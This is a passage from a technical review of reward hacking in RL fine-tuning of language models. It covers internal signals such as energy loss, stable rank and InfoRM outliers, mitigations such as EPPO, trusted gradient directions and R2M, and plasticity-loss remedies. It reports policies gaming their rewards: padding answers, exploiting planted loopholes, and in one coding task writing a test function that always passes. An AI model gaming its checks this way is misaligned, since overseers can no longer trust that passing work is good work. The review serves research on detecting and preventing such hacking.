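where ‖h‖₁, the L1 norm, is the sum of the absolute values in h. If (3, −2, 1) goes in and (1, −1, 1) comes out, the energy loss is 6 − 3 = 3. Miao and colleagues average this over all the tokens of an answer.

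Energy loss rose gradually during PPO in four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on both dialogue and summarization, mostly because the last layer's output got smaller. To connect this to hacking, the researchers had GPT-4 label the dialogue answers using a list of common symptoms, such as redundancy and excessive caution. Energy loss increased more for answers labelled as hacked than for the others. People agreed with GPT-4's labels more than 95% of the time, but the labels identify symptoms of hacking and don't measure a gap between proxy and true reward.

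Energy loss depends on the size of activations, not their rank. Halving every feature vector halves its norm but leaves all the rank measures unchanged. In these models, a normalization step rescales the last layer's output before the model computes token probabilities, so uniform shrinkage wouldn't change the answers. The L1 norm can also fall while a vector's Euclidean length stays the same. For example, (1, 1, 1, 1) and (2, 0, 0, 0) have the same length, but their L1 norms are 4 and 2. Rising energy loss could therefore mean that each vector is concentrated on fewer units. Feature rank can still be high if different inputs use different units.

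#### The bound on contextual relevance

Miao and colleagues argue that high energy loss makes answers depend less on their prompts. Their theorem limits the mutual information between the prompt X and the answer Y, which measures how much one reveals about the other:

I(X; Y) ≤ E[(ΔE(X) + α)²] / (2σ²) + log √(2πσ²).

Here σ is a positive constant, and α is the average norm of the layer's output minus the average norm of its input. The squared term is smallest when ΔE equals −α. Below that threshold, a rise in energy loss lowers the limit on how much information the answer can carry about the prompt. Above it, a rise in energy loss raises the limit, and Miao and colleagues do not establish what happens to relevance there.

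But by these definitions, −α is the model's average energy loss, so the expected squared term is the variance of energy loss across prompts. Raising every prompt's energy loss by the same amount therefore does not change the limit, and the theorem does not explain why a general rise in energy loss should make answers less relevant. The proof also wrongly assumes that a probability density cannot exceed 1, when the density in question is an infinitely tall spike. A second theorem, stated in terms of the output norm, relies on the same assumption.

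The measurements are better evidence. For dialogue, the researchers compared how well a model predicts an answer with and without the context, and found that answers with very high energy loss depended less on the context.

#### Penalizing energy loss

Their algorithm, EPPO, subtracts a penalty from the reward:

r̂ = r − η · |ΔE_SFT − ΔE_RL|.

ΔE_SFT is the energy loss of the supervised model before RL, ΔE_RL is the current policy's energy loss on the same prompt, and η sets the strength of the penalty. The table shows the percentage of comparisons that EPPO won, tied and lost with Llama3-8B, as judged by GPT-4.

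| Prompts | Against plain PPO | Against PPO with a KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, helpfulness | 76 / 17 / 7 | 59 / 30 / 11 |
| Anthropic, harmlessness | 78 / 12 / 10 | 46 / 33 / 21 |
| AlpacaFarm | 68 / 20 / 12 | 51 / 29 / 20 |
| Reddit summaries | 66 / 21 / 13 | 57 / 25 / 18 |

Plain PPO's win rate against the supervised model dropped late in training, while EPPO's did not. EPPO's lead over the KL penalty was sometimes small. With Mistral-7B on the harmlessness prompts, EPPO won 36% of comparisons and lost 34%.

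This is good evidence that a signal from inside the policy can help control hacking, but weaker evidence that the internal change causes hacking. The penalty enters through the reward, so PPO makes answers with unusual energy loss less likely but does not directly optimize the activations. Because the penalty uses an absolute difference, it penalizes any departure from the supervised model's energy loss, in either direction. In that respect it resembles a KL penalty measured elsewhere in the network.

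Miao and colleagues interpret EPPO as a form of entropy regularization because they derive the same limit for the entropy of the answers, assuming that each prompt has only one possible answer. If they are right, EPPO fits the common-cause view well. The result could also fit the causal view, but only if a fall in activation size counts as a kind of collapse.

As with feature rank, running the hacked answers through the supervised model as well would show whether high energy loss comes from the text or from changes to the network.

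### Confining updates to trusted directions

Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied weights instead of activations in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*. At each checkpoint, they subtracted a weight matrix's initial values from its current values and found the dominant output direction of the change. In a run without hacking, the directions at steps 20 and 80 had an average cosine similarity of about 0.8. In a hacking run, the average was roughly 0.2 lower, and the similarity fell below 0.1 in a few layers.

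Hacking could easily have caused this rotation. In ordinary training the proxy reward reached about 0.9 within 50 steps, so between the two checkpoints the policy probably learned to exploit the loophole. Learning a new exploit should move the weights in new directions, regardless of what led the policy to it.

The intervention is more interesting. Deng and colleagues first gave the model a few steps of supervised training on clean data. They took the K strongest output directions of the resulting weight change, u₁ to u_K, with strengths σ₁ to σ_K. During RL they replaced each gradient G with

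G′ = Σᵢ αᵢ uᵢuᵢᵀG, where αᵢ = σᵢ / Σⱼ σⱼ.

The method removes any part of the gradient outside the K directions, so with plain gradient steps, the total RL update to each matrix has rank at most K. If K is 2 and the strengths are 3 and 1, the method keeps three-quarters of the gradient's component along the first direction and a quarter of its component along the second.

They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on about 24,000 mathematics problems whose prompts contained a planted loophole, and measured the true reward on problems without it.

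| Method | Peak true reward | After 1 epoch | After 2 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RL | 0.505 | 0.190 | 0.00 |
| Gradient regularization | 0.509 | 0.39 | 0.00 |
| Sharpness-aware minimization | 0.525 | 0.44 | 0.00 |
| 1 trusted direction | 0.522 | 0.516 | 0.514 |
| 5 trusted directions | 0.530 | 0.518 | 0.529 |
| 10 trusted directions | 0.541 | 0.532 | 0.510 |

Gradient regularization, which did well in Ackermann and colleagues' tests, only delayed the decline here. The trusted directions preserved nearly all of the true reward for two epochs, and using fewer directions delayed hacking for longer. The proxy reward reached the hacking level after about 200 steps with five or ten directions, but did not reach it within 400 steps with one.

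These results count against any simple rule that low rank is bad, but they concern update rank, not feature rank. Low update rank doesn't protect against hacking by itself, since the policies that hacked in Moya and colleagues' digit task and the two models that hacked most in Khalifa and colleagues' experiments all used low-rank adapters. The trusted directions probably help because they come from clean examples, which bring information about the real task into RL. That fits the sceptical view, in which better information about correctness should reduce hacking whatever happens to the features. Deng and colleagues could test whether the number of directions or their source matters by confining a run to the same number of random directions.

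The policy may also have hacked less because training changed it less. The projection discards most of each gradient, and the table compares methods after equal amounts of training, not at equal KL or equal proxy reward. The table may also end too early to show later hacking. If the stated batch size counts sampled answers, two epochs are about 190 steps, so the last column stops just before the point up to which the five- and ten-direction runs are known to have resisted hacking. Deng and colleagues describe the work as preliminary. It covers one small model and one planted loophole, and the method needs clean data, which developers may not have for the tasks where hacking worries them most.

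### Rank as the reward

If a rich internal representation makes answers better, rewarding it directly should improve them. Tang and Yang's method, SR-GRPO, comes close to doing this. It samples eight answers to each prompt and passes each one through a frozen copy of the starting model. The reward is the stable rank of the answer's last-layer token vectors, and GRPO reinforces the answers that score highest. The method needs no human labels or answer key.

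The first experiment tested whether stable rank predicts answer quality, using 2,985 pairs of answers from RewardBench, a test for reward models. With Qwen3-8B, the answer with the higher stable rank was the preferred one 84.04% of the time, compared with 83.70% when the same model rated each answer from 1 to 5. With the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, stable rank scored 75.95% and the best alternative scored 65.85%. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, stable rank scored only 68.36%.

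Other measures of rank did far worse on the same pairs. With Qwen3-8B, an entropy-based effective rank, which uses the same formula as the original RankMe, scored 54.50%, barely above chance. The number of directions needed to reach 95% of the variance scored 61.91%. Better answers are less dominated by a single direction, which is all that stable rank detects, but these results don't support the broader claim that they have richer representations. Tang and Yang credit stable rank's success to its use of all the singular values, but the entropy-based measure uses them all too.

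RL with this reward improved both of the 1.5-billion-parameter models tested. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct's average over four mathematics tests rose from 28.0% to 32.4%, compared with 27.3% for a policy trained on a conventional reward model of similar size. Its chat rating rose by 26 points, compared with 7 for the conventional reward model. But more than half of the average mathematics gain came from three extra correct answers on a 30-problem test, and a policy that learned from its own ratings made the same gain on that test. The other model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, improved most on OlympiadBench, from 43.6% to 58.5%, but every reward tested raised its score there to at least 55%.

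#### Can a policy game the rank?

Tang and Yang point out that scoring with a frozen model prevents the policy from manipulating the reward by changing its own geometry. If the reward came from the policy's own features, training could raise it without improving the text. Suppose that one direction holds 90% of the sum of squares in the token vectors, which gives a stable rank of 1.11. Halving the activations along that direction raises the stable rank of the same text to 1.44, provided that the direction still has the largest sum of squares.

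The policy can still choose text that the frozen model represents with a high stable rank. Answers with higher stable rank tended to be shorter (with a correlation of −0.29 with the number of tokens), have a more varied vocabulary (0.24), and contain fewer connecting words, such as "first" and "then". Favoring these traits is reasonable among ordinary answers and counteracts the usual padding. But under heavier optimization, a policy might leave out steps that a reader needs, or string together unrelated words so that no direction dominates. Extremely short answers would not score well, since an answer's stable rank cannot exceed its number of tokens.

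Stable rank is therefore one more proxy reward, and even with the best model it scored the wrong answer higher in about a sixth of the RewardBench pairs. The training runs used a light KL penalty, and the published scores compare finished policies, so they don't show whether quality would peak and then fall, as it did in Gao and colleagues' experiments. They also don't show whether the policy's own features became richer, and the results don't favour any of the three views.

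*Right Makes Might* (2026) proposes Hidden-Align, which rewards correct answers for having hidden states similar to one another at a chosen position, so that different lines of reasoning end in a common representation. This doesn't conflict with SR-GRPO, which favours variety among the tokens within a single answer. Neither method controls whether the policy represents different prompts differently.

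### Compressing the reward model

The reward model has features too, and here researchers have reduced the information they carry on purpose. Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, blame much reward hacking on reward models that learn spurious cues, such as length, from preference data. Their remedy is an information bottleneck, a narrow internal representation S between the text X and the predicted preference Y. Training maximizes

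I(S; Y) − β · I(X; S | Y).

The first term rewards S for predicting which answer people prefer. The second penalizes it for any other information about the text.

In practice, the network gives each answer a mean and a standard deviation for every dimension of S, then adds random noise scaled by that standard deviation. A dimension with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for every answer is pure noise and adds no penalty. If a dimension has mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5 for some answer, the penalty is about 2.3β. Training therefore keeps a dimension only if it improves the predicted preferences enough to outweigh its penalty.

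Compression can help a reward model even if it would harm a policy, because a reward model has to ignore most of the differences between texts that a policy has to produce. Suppose a reward model represents quality and length separately, and scores an answer as quality + 0.3 × length. A policy can then gain reward by padding its answers. If a bottleneck removes the length dimension, the reward model's features have one direction instead of two, and padding no longer raises the score. A policy that lost a direction might no longer distinguish two prompts that need different answers.

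However, the bottleneck keeps any cue that predicts the labels, even a spurious one. If the people who compared the answers consistently favoured long ones, length will pass through the bottleneck along with quality. Compression should be best at removing cues that predict preferences weakly or only by accident.

#### Effects on hacking

Miao and colleagues tested InfoRM in a simulation like Gao's, with a 1.4-billion-parameter policy and a larger model as the gold standard. With an ordinary reward model, the gold score eventually fell while the proxy score kept rising. With InfoRM, both kept rising, even when the researchers flipped a quarter of the preference labels. This is stronger evidence than most in this area because it includes a measured true reward. The intervention did not change the policy's architecture or the RL algorithm, so the result fits the views that trace overoptimization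 to errors in the reward. The result does not rule out the causal view, since the better reward may also have limited collapse in the policy's features.

*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) extended the work to policies with 7 or 8 billion parameters. InfoRM predicted preferences about as well as ordinary reward models on familiar data and better on unfamiliar data. With Llama2-7B, for example, its accuracy on RewardBench was 68.7%, compared with 64.9% for the ordinary model. GPT-4 also preferred the policies trained with InfoRM. On helpfulness prompts, the Llama2-7B policy won 58.5% of comparisons with the policy trained on an ordinary reward model and lost 13.9%.

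InfoRM's advantage was less consistent against an ordinary reward model with a KL penalty. On the harmlessness prompts, the Llama2-7B policy trained with InfoRM won 34.9% of comparisons and lost 28.4%, but the Qwen2.5-7B policy won 29.7% and lost 37.8%. In the energy-loss study, adding EPPO to InfoRM helped most on these prompts, where the combination beat InfoRM alone by 60% to 15%. Some hacking evidently remained with InfoRM, so the policy still needed to be constrained.

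#### Hacked answers as outliers

The compressed space turned out to be useful for detecting hacks. The researchers recorded where the supervised model's answers lie in it, with average μ and covariance matrix Σ, and measured how far a new answer s lies from them by the Mahalanobis distance:

D = √((s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ)).

This distance is measured in standard deviations. If answers have a standard deviation of 10 along one axis and 1 along another, a shift of 5 gives a distance of 0.5 along the first and 5 along the second. The Euclidean distance would be 5 in both cases.

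Across four language models and fifteen datasets, answers that GPT-4 labelled as hacked lay much farther out than normal ones. Miao and colleagues compared measures on Llama2-7B and found that the two groups overlapped heavily in Euclidean distance, while cosine distance was near zero for every answer. So the hacked answers seem to stand out along directions in which normal answers hardly vary. Measures dominated by the strongest directions, such as stable rank, could easily miss such a change.

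Outliers in an ordinary reward model's features did not reliably correspond to hacks, so it is hard to describe hacking as a geometric event that would appear in any network. In the compressed space, hacking looks like answers moving into unfamiliar regions, much as Gao and colleagues' account of distribution shift would suggest, rather than different answers collapsing onto one another.

The outliers also provide a warning signal, which is the share of answers whose distance would be exceeded by less than 1% of the supervised model's answers if those followed a multivariate normal distribution. This share stayed low early in RL and then rose sharply. An intervention called IBL lowers each answer's reward in proportion to its distance. On the harmlessness prompts, adding IBL turned Qwen2.5-7B's loss to the ordinary reward model with a KL penalty into a 33.9% to 27.1% win. IBL restrains the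 policy's answers using the judge's geometry, so we can't learn about the policy's own features from it.

The energy-loss study used InfoRM's outliers to label hacked summaries because GPT-4 could not reliably identify them from a simple description. Its summarization results therefore show that two internal signals, energy loss and outliers, agree with each other, but there was no separate judgment of which summaries were hacks.

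#### A limit to compression

A reward model can also discard too much information. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) splits a reward model's features into two parts and computes the reward from only one of them. An extra network learns to predict preferences from the other part, and training alters the features to make it fail. This pushes anything relevant to the reward into the part used to compute it.

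The researchers warn that such a restriction alone can produce degenerate features that carry almost no information, so they require the two parts together to reconstruct the original features. The reward then depends on less information, but the model as a whole does not have to discard any. They report more accurate reward models and better policies on mathematics and dialogue, with less sensitivity to length and flattery. The results support selectively compressing what the reward depends on, which is different from a general loss of rank.

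### Showing the policy's hidden states to the judge

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) introduces R2M, a system meant to keep the reward model accurate as the policy changes. R2M gives the reward model the policy's last-layer hidden states along with the text, and a small attention module combines these states with the reward model's own summary of the answer. After each policy update, R2M retrains only this module and the final scoring layer. It trains on pairs of the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt, so it needs no new human labels.

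The following results are for Llama3-8B-Instruct trained with RLOO. The score is the win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark, corrected for answer length.

| Reward model | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Frozen | 28.4 |
| Scoring layer retrained, no hidden states | 31.0 |
| Hidden states added, new module untrained | 24.4 |
| R2M with random noise in place of hidden states | 25.4 |
| R2M | 34.5 |

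Retraining the scoring layer accounts for 2.6 points of the gain, and R2M adds another 3.5. The hidden states must contain useful information, since random noise made the result worse than with a frozen reward model. R2M also raised the reward model's accuracy on held-out preference pairs from 72.3% to 78.6% by the end of this run.

This result is hard to reconcile with severe collapse, at least in these runs, because policy features that were nearly identical across inputs could hardly have helped another model score answers. *Right Makes Might* (2026) reports similar earlier evidence from Guo and colleagues, who found that a linear readout of hidden states predicts reward nearly as well as a full reward model. Both findings are still compatible with a partial loss of rank, because a few surviving directions might be enough to predict quality.

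Policies trained with R2M also moved farther from the reference model in KL divergence, yet still produced better answers. KL distance alone therefore explains hacking poorly, as it did in Ackermann and colleagues' summarization runs.

R2M's reward depends on the policy's current hidden states, so a change in those states could raise the score of an unchanged answer. Tang and Yang avoided this risk by freezing their scoring model. Retraining in every round may correct such errors, but it could also reinforce them because the training pairs come from the reward model's own ranking. Huang and colleagues found no sign of this in the final quality of their policies. However, their dialogue runs used only 51,200 sampled answers, and a longer run would be a harder test.

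### The missing experiment

None of these studies changed the policy's feature rank while holding everything else fixed. Proximal Feature Optimization acted on a policy's features, but in agents whose proxy and true rewards were essentially the same. *Pessimism's Paradox* varied the strength of preference training but didn't measure features. A decisive experiment would vary feature rank alone and compare the true reward of policies at the same KL and proxy reward.

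*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) illustrates why KL matters. In its coding task, a policy could cheat by writing its own test function that always passed. Without regularization, the hacking rate under the training prompt reached 49.8%. A stronger KL penalty suppressed the hacking, but accuracy then stayed within 3 points of the untrained model's, so the policy had learned little. An intervention on features could also reduce hacking simply by preventing the policy from learning.

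Gao and colleagues' set-up would suit this experiment. Researchers could start several groups of runs from the same policy. In the first group, they would add a term to the training loss that raises the rank of the last layer's features on a fixed set of varied prompts. In the second, the term would lower that rank. A third group would need a penalty that restricts feature movement about as much without changing rank, because restricting movement could itself reduce hacking. All the groups should keep average feature size constant, because shrinking activations have been linked to hacked answers.

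The change in rank would have to be large, because a difference of 5%, like the one in Tülu, could have no effect even if a severe collapse were disastrous. The researchers should also report more than one measure of rank, since stable rank and effective rank behaved differently on RewardBench. They would also need many random seeds. If one group collapsed in five of ten seeds, as in the experiment Gupta and Joshi describe, and another in eight of ten, a difference at least that large would arise by chance about a third of the time.

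If the researchers saved checkpoints frequently, they could match policies from different groups by KL and proxy reward. Only the causal view predicts that the low-rank policies will have lower true reward than their matches.

However, if low rank makes hacking worse by letting updates carry the policy farther, comparing policies at equal KL would hide that effect, so the same runs should also be compared after equal numbers of training steps, with KL free to differ. If low-rank policies hacked more at equal steps but not at equal KL, collapse would contribute to hacking by letting the policy move farther, and an ordinary KL penalty might be enough to limit this effect. If they hacked more in both comparisons, distance from the reference model would not fully explain the difference, and the case for protecting the features themselves would be much stronger.

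## Would the deep-RL remedies work on language models?

Deep-RL researchers have developed dozens of ways to preserve a network's plasticity, or ability to learn. If damage inside the policy contributes to reward hacking, some of these methods might reduce the hacking. But they can help only if the language model has lost plasticity, and they might also make the policy better at learning to hack the reward.

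### Does long training make language models less plastic?

The best evidence comes from pretraining. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) trained transformers with 5 million to 314 million non-embedding parameters on eight languages in turn, starting with English and Chinese and ending with Russian, with 5 billion tokens of each. They ran up to 48 of these cycles, each with fresh text. After each cycle, they trained a copy of the model on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese and then discarded the copy. They measured how quickly the copy learned by the area under its loss curve, where a larger area means slower learning.

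All the models eventually got slower at learning Vietnamese. The models with 5 and 12 million parameters declined from the first cycle on, and the model with 83 million declined from the seventh. The largest model first improved by more than 1.5%, because the other languages helped it with Vietnamese. The declines were small enough that differences between the training languages often hid them.

The onset fitted a power law,

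T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ · P^0.8269,

where P is the number of parameters and T is the number of 5-billion-token blocks before learning starts to slow. Doubling a model's size delays the onset by a factor of about 1.8. The law predicts an onset after 1.8 trillion tokens for a model with 1 billion parameters, and after about 9 trillion for one with 7 billion. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues point out that this agrees with work by Springer and colleagues (2025). They found that 1-billion-parameter models fine-tuned less well after more than 2 trillion tokens of pretraining, but saw no consistent decline in 7-billion-parameter models at 2 trillion. The fit is rough, though, and the second prediction is for a model 22 times larger than any in the experiment.

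An RL run of 2,000 steps, with 1,024 answers of 2,000 tokens each per step, comes to about 4 billion tokens, which is less than one block. The law describes next-token prediction at learning rates about a thousand times higher than those typical of RL, so it doesn't show that RL itself is harmless. But it suggests that a policy with low plasticity probably lost its plasticity before RL began.

Models can lose plasticity without sudden changes of task. The three smallest models that the researchers tested this way also lost plasticity on a constant mixture of all eight languages, although one of them took longer to fall below its first score (475 billion tokens, compared with 320 billion). *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) found that plasticity loss matters less when tasks change gradually. RL fine-tuning is probably closer to this case, since the policy's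 answers usually shift a little at a time.

Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues also looked for signs of plasticity loss inside the networks, though they did not measure feature rank. No sign matched the decline in every model. More than 95% of the units in one layer of the 53-million-parameter model went dormant. In the 12-million-parameter model, which lost the most plasticity, dormancy stopped rising after the fifth cycle while learning kept getting slower. Weights usually grew, but in the 106-million-parameter model they shrank for twelve cycles after the decline began. Some attention heads, which combine information from earlier tokens, came to weight all tokens almost equally and others to rely on very few, but the timing varied between models. A remedy that targets one of these signs could therefore remove the sign without restoring plasticity.

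### When too much supervised training spoils RL

In *When RL Fails after SFT*, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned EvoLM-4B on mathematics examples for 2 or 32 epochs, then ran the same GRPO training on both versions. The 32-epoch version scored slightly higher before RL but clearly lower after it.

Their repair, called Rejuvenation, begins by averaging the over-trained weights with those of the base model:

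θ = α·θ_SFT + (1 − α)·θ_base, with α = 0.5.

They then find the tokens where fine-tuning changed the model's entropy most and estimate how much each neuron contributes to the model's score for those tokens. For each token, they restore the top 1% of neurons to their base values. The table shows the average of each model's mean score on five mathematics tests and its mean score on three tests of other subjects.

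| Starting point for RL | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| 2 epochs of fine-tuning | 9.1 | 17.0 |
| 32 epochs | 10.0 | 14.9 |
| 32 epochs, averaged with base | not reported | 17.0 |
| 32 epochs, averaged and partly restored | 5.4 | 17.5 |

Most of the repair's benefit comes from averaging the weights. Restoring neurons added half a point at the chosen setting, but restoring 0.5% or 4% per token scored 16.7 and 15.6, both worse than averaging alone. The differences were smaller for Qwen3-8B, which the researchers trained to use tools. Its average score after RL was 53.8 with moderate fine-tuning, 52.5 with excessive fine-tuning and 53.9 with the repair.

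Liu and colleagues define plasticity as the ability to improve under RL, which is broader than the ability to fit new targets. The over-trained model may have failed partly because its answers varied too little. Its entropy was 0.024 per token, compared with 0.184 after moderate fine-tuning. Over a 200-token answer, the over-trained model's entropy adds up to 4.8, equivalent to a choice among about 120 equally likely answers, while the moderately tuned model's adds up to 36.8. GRPO learns from differences in reward between answers, so a policy with so little variation could improve slowly even if its network could still fit new targets well.

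The over-trained model also had much larger gradients during RL, but its weights moved less, which suggests a problem with the optimization. Adam might explain this, because its updates shrink when large gradients keep changing direction and cancel out. Training copies of both models on new supervised examples would help distinguish low plasticity from low output diversity. A network with low plasticity would learn these examples slowly too, but low output diversity would matter much less because the targets wouldn't depend on the model's own samples.

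### Stalls without plasticity loss

When every answer in a group earns the same reward, GRPO gets no signal from that prompt. With eight independent answers, this happens less than 1% of the time if the policy succeeds on half its attempts, but 92% of the time if it succeeds on 99% or on 1% of them. Verma (2026) calls this advantage collapse in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*. If a run's reward stays at zero, Verma recommends first checking the variation within groups and the code that extracts the answer. Resetting neurons would not help such a run, but prompts of more suitable difficulty or a reward with partial credit might.

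The algorithm also affects how much a small difference in reward counts. *Long-MDR* (Tai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses RLOO, which doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation. Two answers with rewards of 0.80 and 0.30 get advantages of +0.50 and −0.50, while two answers whose rewards differ by 0.02 get only +0.02 and −0.02. GRPO does divide by the standard deviation, so it would give both pairs the same advantages.

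Tai and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter research agent to use up to 75 rounds of web searches and other tools per question. Its entropy dropped sharply before it had learned all it could. When entropy kept falling while the reward stayed flat, they restored the weights and optimizer statistics from the last checkpoint before the collapse, then resumed training with a lower learning rate and a stronger entropy bonus. Validation scores improved, but the score after the restart was measured with the full 75 rounds, which may account for part of the gain.

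Resetting to an earlier checkpoint suits language models because the earlier weights keep what the model learned in pretraining. But a successful rollback doesn't prove that the later policy had lost plasticity, because rolling back also restores output diversity. A policy can also lose the ability to solve some problems through interference, as Nguyen and colleagues found in RLVR, and resetting dormant units would not directly address that.

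### Resets to random weights

In deep RL, a hard reset replaces whole layers with new random weights. A soft reset, also called shrink and perturb, mixes old and new:

θ_new = α·θ_old + (1 − α)·ψ,

where ψ is a fresh random initialization. Klein and colleagues describe an Atari agent that resets its early layers softly, with α around 0.8, and its last layers completely. This lets it make up to 16 updates per step of play, compared with one update every four steps in the original DQN.

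Hard resets work best when the agent can relearn what it lost from a replay buffer. Even then, *AltNet* (2025) reports that full resets cause sharp drops in performance. For a language model, the equivalent of the buffer would be its pretraining corpus. Even resetting only the output layer would leave the model choosing almost at random among perhaps 150,000 tokens. In models that use the same matrix for input and output tokens, the reset would also erase the representation of every input token.

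Plasticity injection avoids this damage. It freezes the existing output layers and adds two identical sets of new layers, one trainable and one frozen. The frozen set's output is subtracted from the trainable set's, so the two cancel at first and the network's outputs do not change, but it gains new weights to train. Developers could do this in a language model without erasing anything. Adding a new low-rank adapter has a similar effect, because the product of its two matrices, BA, normally starts at zero.

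Results from PPO, the deep-RL algorithm closest to RLHF, are mixed. *PRIME* (2026) cites a study by Juliani and Ash in which plasticity injection failed to carry over from value-based agents to PPO. Klein and colleagues report that well-tuned soft resets worked in the same study. But a soft reset toward random weights would add noise to everything a language model knows, so resetting toward the base weights is a better option.

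### Replacing dormant neurons

ReDo, which Sokar and colleagues introduced along with their dormancy score, periodically checks for dormant neurons, gives them new random incoming weights, and sets their outgoing weights to zero. Continual backpropagation resets the least useful neurons in each layer the same way, but judges usefulness by both activations and weights. It updates its scores after every gradient step, which takes a lot of memory and computation. Klein and colleagues report that ReDo helped DQN on Atari more than it helped SAC on simulated bodies.

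Replacing a neuron that is inactive on all text would do little immediate harm to a language model, because the neuron was adding almost nothing to the output. The risk is in deciding which neurons are inactive. If developers measured activity on the mathematics prompts they use for RL, neurons that matter only for chemistry or Vietnamese could look dormant, and replacing them would erase that knowledge. A broad sample of text would reduce the risk, though it could still miss rare knowledge. Activation scores may also be a poor guide in transformers, for the reasons that Liu and colleagues give in *Measure gradients, not activations!*

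Rejuvenation does almost the reverse. It targets neurons with a large influence on over-confident predictions and restores their base values instead of drawing new ones at random. Highly influential neurons seem to have been part of the problem, at least in the over-trained model.

### Pulling weights toward their starting values

A gentler remedy adds a penalty to the training loss:

L′ = L + λ‖θ − θ₀‖²,

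where θ₀ holds the initial weights and λ sets the strength. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticine*, a software framework for comparing such remedies, call this regenerative regularization. In deep RL, θ₀ is random and contains no knowledge, but a random network learns quickly. In a language model, θ₀ can be the pretrained weights, so the penalty preserves knowledge as well. One variant in Klein and colleagues' survey sorts both sets of weights by size before comparing them, which lets individual weights move further. This would be riskier for a language model, whose knowledge depends on which weight has which value.

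Ordinary weight decay instead pulls weights toward zero. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues used a standard decay of 0.1 and still saw plasticity loss. They cite a 2026 study by Han and colleagues in which stronger decay improved language models' plasticity, even though it raised the pretraining loss.

#### Reset Replay

*Sample-efficient LLM Optimization with Reset Replay* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies soft resets to preference training. Its method, LoRR, usually goes over each batch of prompts three times. On each pass, the policy generates five answers per prompt, and a reward model picks the best and worst as a training pair. LoRR mixes in pairs from the original data, moves some weights halfway back to their initial values, and then trains with a combination of DPO and supervised learning. By default, it resets only the output projections, one of several matrices in each layer.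 If training moved these weights by the same amount Δ in the same direction on each pass, their distance from the start would level off at 2Δ, because each reset would halve the distance to Δ and training would add Δ back.

To show why resets might be needed, the researchers updated a 3-billion-parameter Llama model 200 times on one small batch. Training it afterwards on the rest of the data did not restore its mathematics performance. In the main experiments, the same model averaged 26.1% on six mathematics tests after DPO, 27.2% after three rounds of DPO with fresh answers, and 28.4% with LoRR.

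LoRR changes the data and the loss as well as the weights, so the best test of its reset is to remove only that step. Without the reset, accuracy fell from 43.0% to 41.7% on GSM8K and from 37.9% to 36.1% on MATH. Resetting all layers halfway to their pretrained weights cut GSM8K accuracy to 37.8%, about where the model started. So even a reset toward pretrained weights can undo useful learning if it goes too far.

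The advantage over plain DPO was inconsistent across Qwen3 sizes. Average accuracy on the two tests rose from 22.6% to 30.2% for the 0.6-billion-parameter model and from 48.0% to 60.5% for the 14-billion-parameter model. It fell slightly for the 1.7-billion-parameter model, from 44.9% to 44.3%, and for the 8-billion-parameter model, from 43.5% to 41.1%.

It is also uncertain whether LoRR does better than a stronger KL penalty. For Qwen2.5-3B, the researchers report an average of 39.9% for LoRR and at most 39.6% for DPO with a tuned penalty. But elsewhere in the paper, LoRR's average for the same model is 37.95%, in which case the KL penalty would have done better. Nearly all of the discrepancy comes from the two smallest tests, and it amounts to about two problems on each.

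The paper's most direct evidence about the network is the percentage of dormant units during training.

| Step | Llama, DPO | Llama, LoRR | Qwen, DPO | Qwen, LoRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4 | 7.4 | 14.9 | 15.5 |
| 40 | 44.6 | 7.3 | 43.9 | 31.4 |
| 80 | 54.2 | 15.9 | 22.8 | 15.1 |
| 120 | 57.3 | 13.2 | 36.1 | 13.5 |
| 160 | 59.5 | 9.3 | 27.3 | 13.0 |
| 200 | 59.1 | 16.9 | 25.6 | 13.0 |

A unit counts as dormant here when its activation varies very little across tokens, so these figures aren't comparable with those based on Sokar and colleagues' definition. DPO left most of the Llama model's units dormant, and LoRR largely prevented this. In the Qwen model, dormancy under DPO jumped and then partly fell back without any reset. Both methods ended at nearly the same distance from the initial weights (0.908 and 0.909 for Llama), so a smaller final drift can't explain LoRR's lower dormancy.

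Liu and colleagues treat the table as direct evidence that LoRR preserves plasticity. But they did not train these checkpoints on a new task, and in Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues' smallest models, plasticity declined without a rise in dormancy. Liu and colleagues also tested LoRR only with preference methods such as DPO, and they expect PPO and RLVR to need more careful scheduling.

### Weight norms and optimizer statistics

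In a layer followed by normalization, doubling the weights leaves the output unchanged but halves the gradient, so each step changes the network less as the weights grow. *SingularClip* (2026) calls this a falling effective learning rate, equal to the nominal rate divided by the norm of the weights. Normalize-and-project counters it by adding normalization before every nonlinearity and regularly rescaling each layer's weights to their initial norm. Klein and colleagues note that the decay caused by growing weights is also useful, so developers who remove it may have to add an explicit learning-rate schedule.

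Transformers already have normalization, but usually at the start of each block instead of directly before the nonlinearity. Adding more would change a pretrained model's outputs, so developers would need to add it before pretraining. Rescaling the weights to their norm at the start of RL is safer, but there may be little to correct. A hundred million weights of typical size 0.02 have a combined norm of 200. Moving the whole weight vector by 0.9, about as far as the Llama model moved in the LoRR experiments, can change that norm by at most 0.5%. Rescaling makes more sense after very long pretraining or excessive fine-tuning, where the weights grow noticeably.

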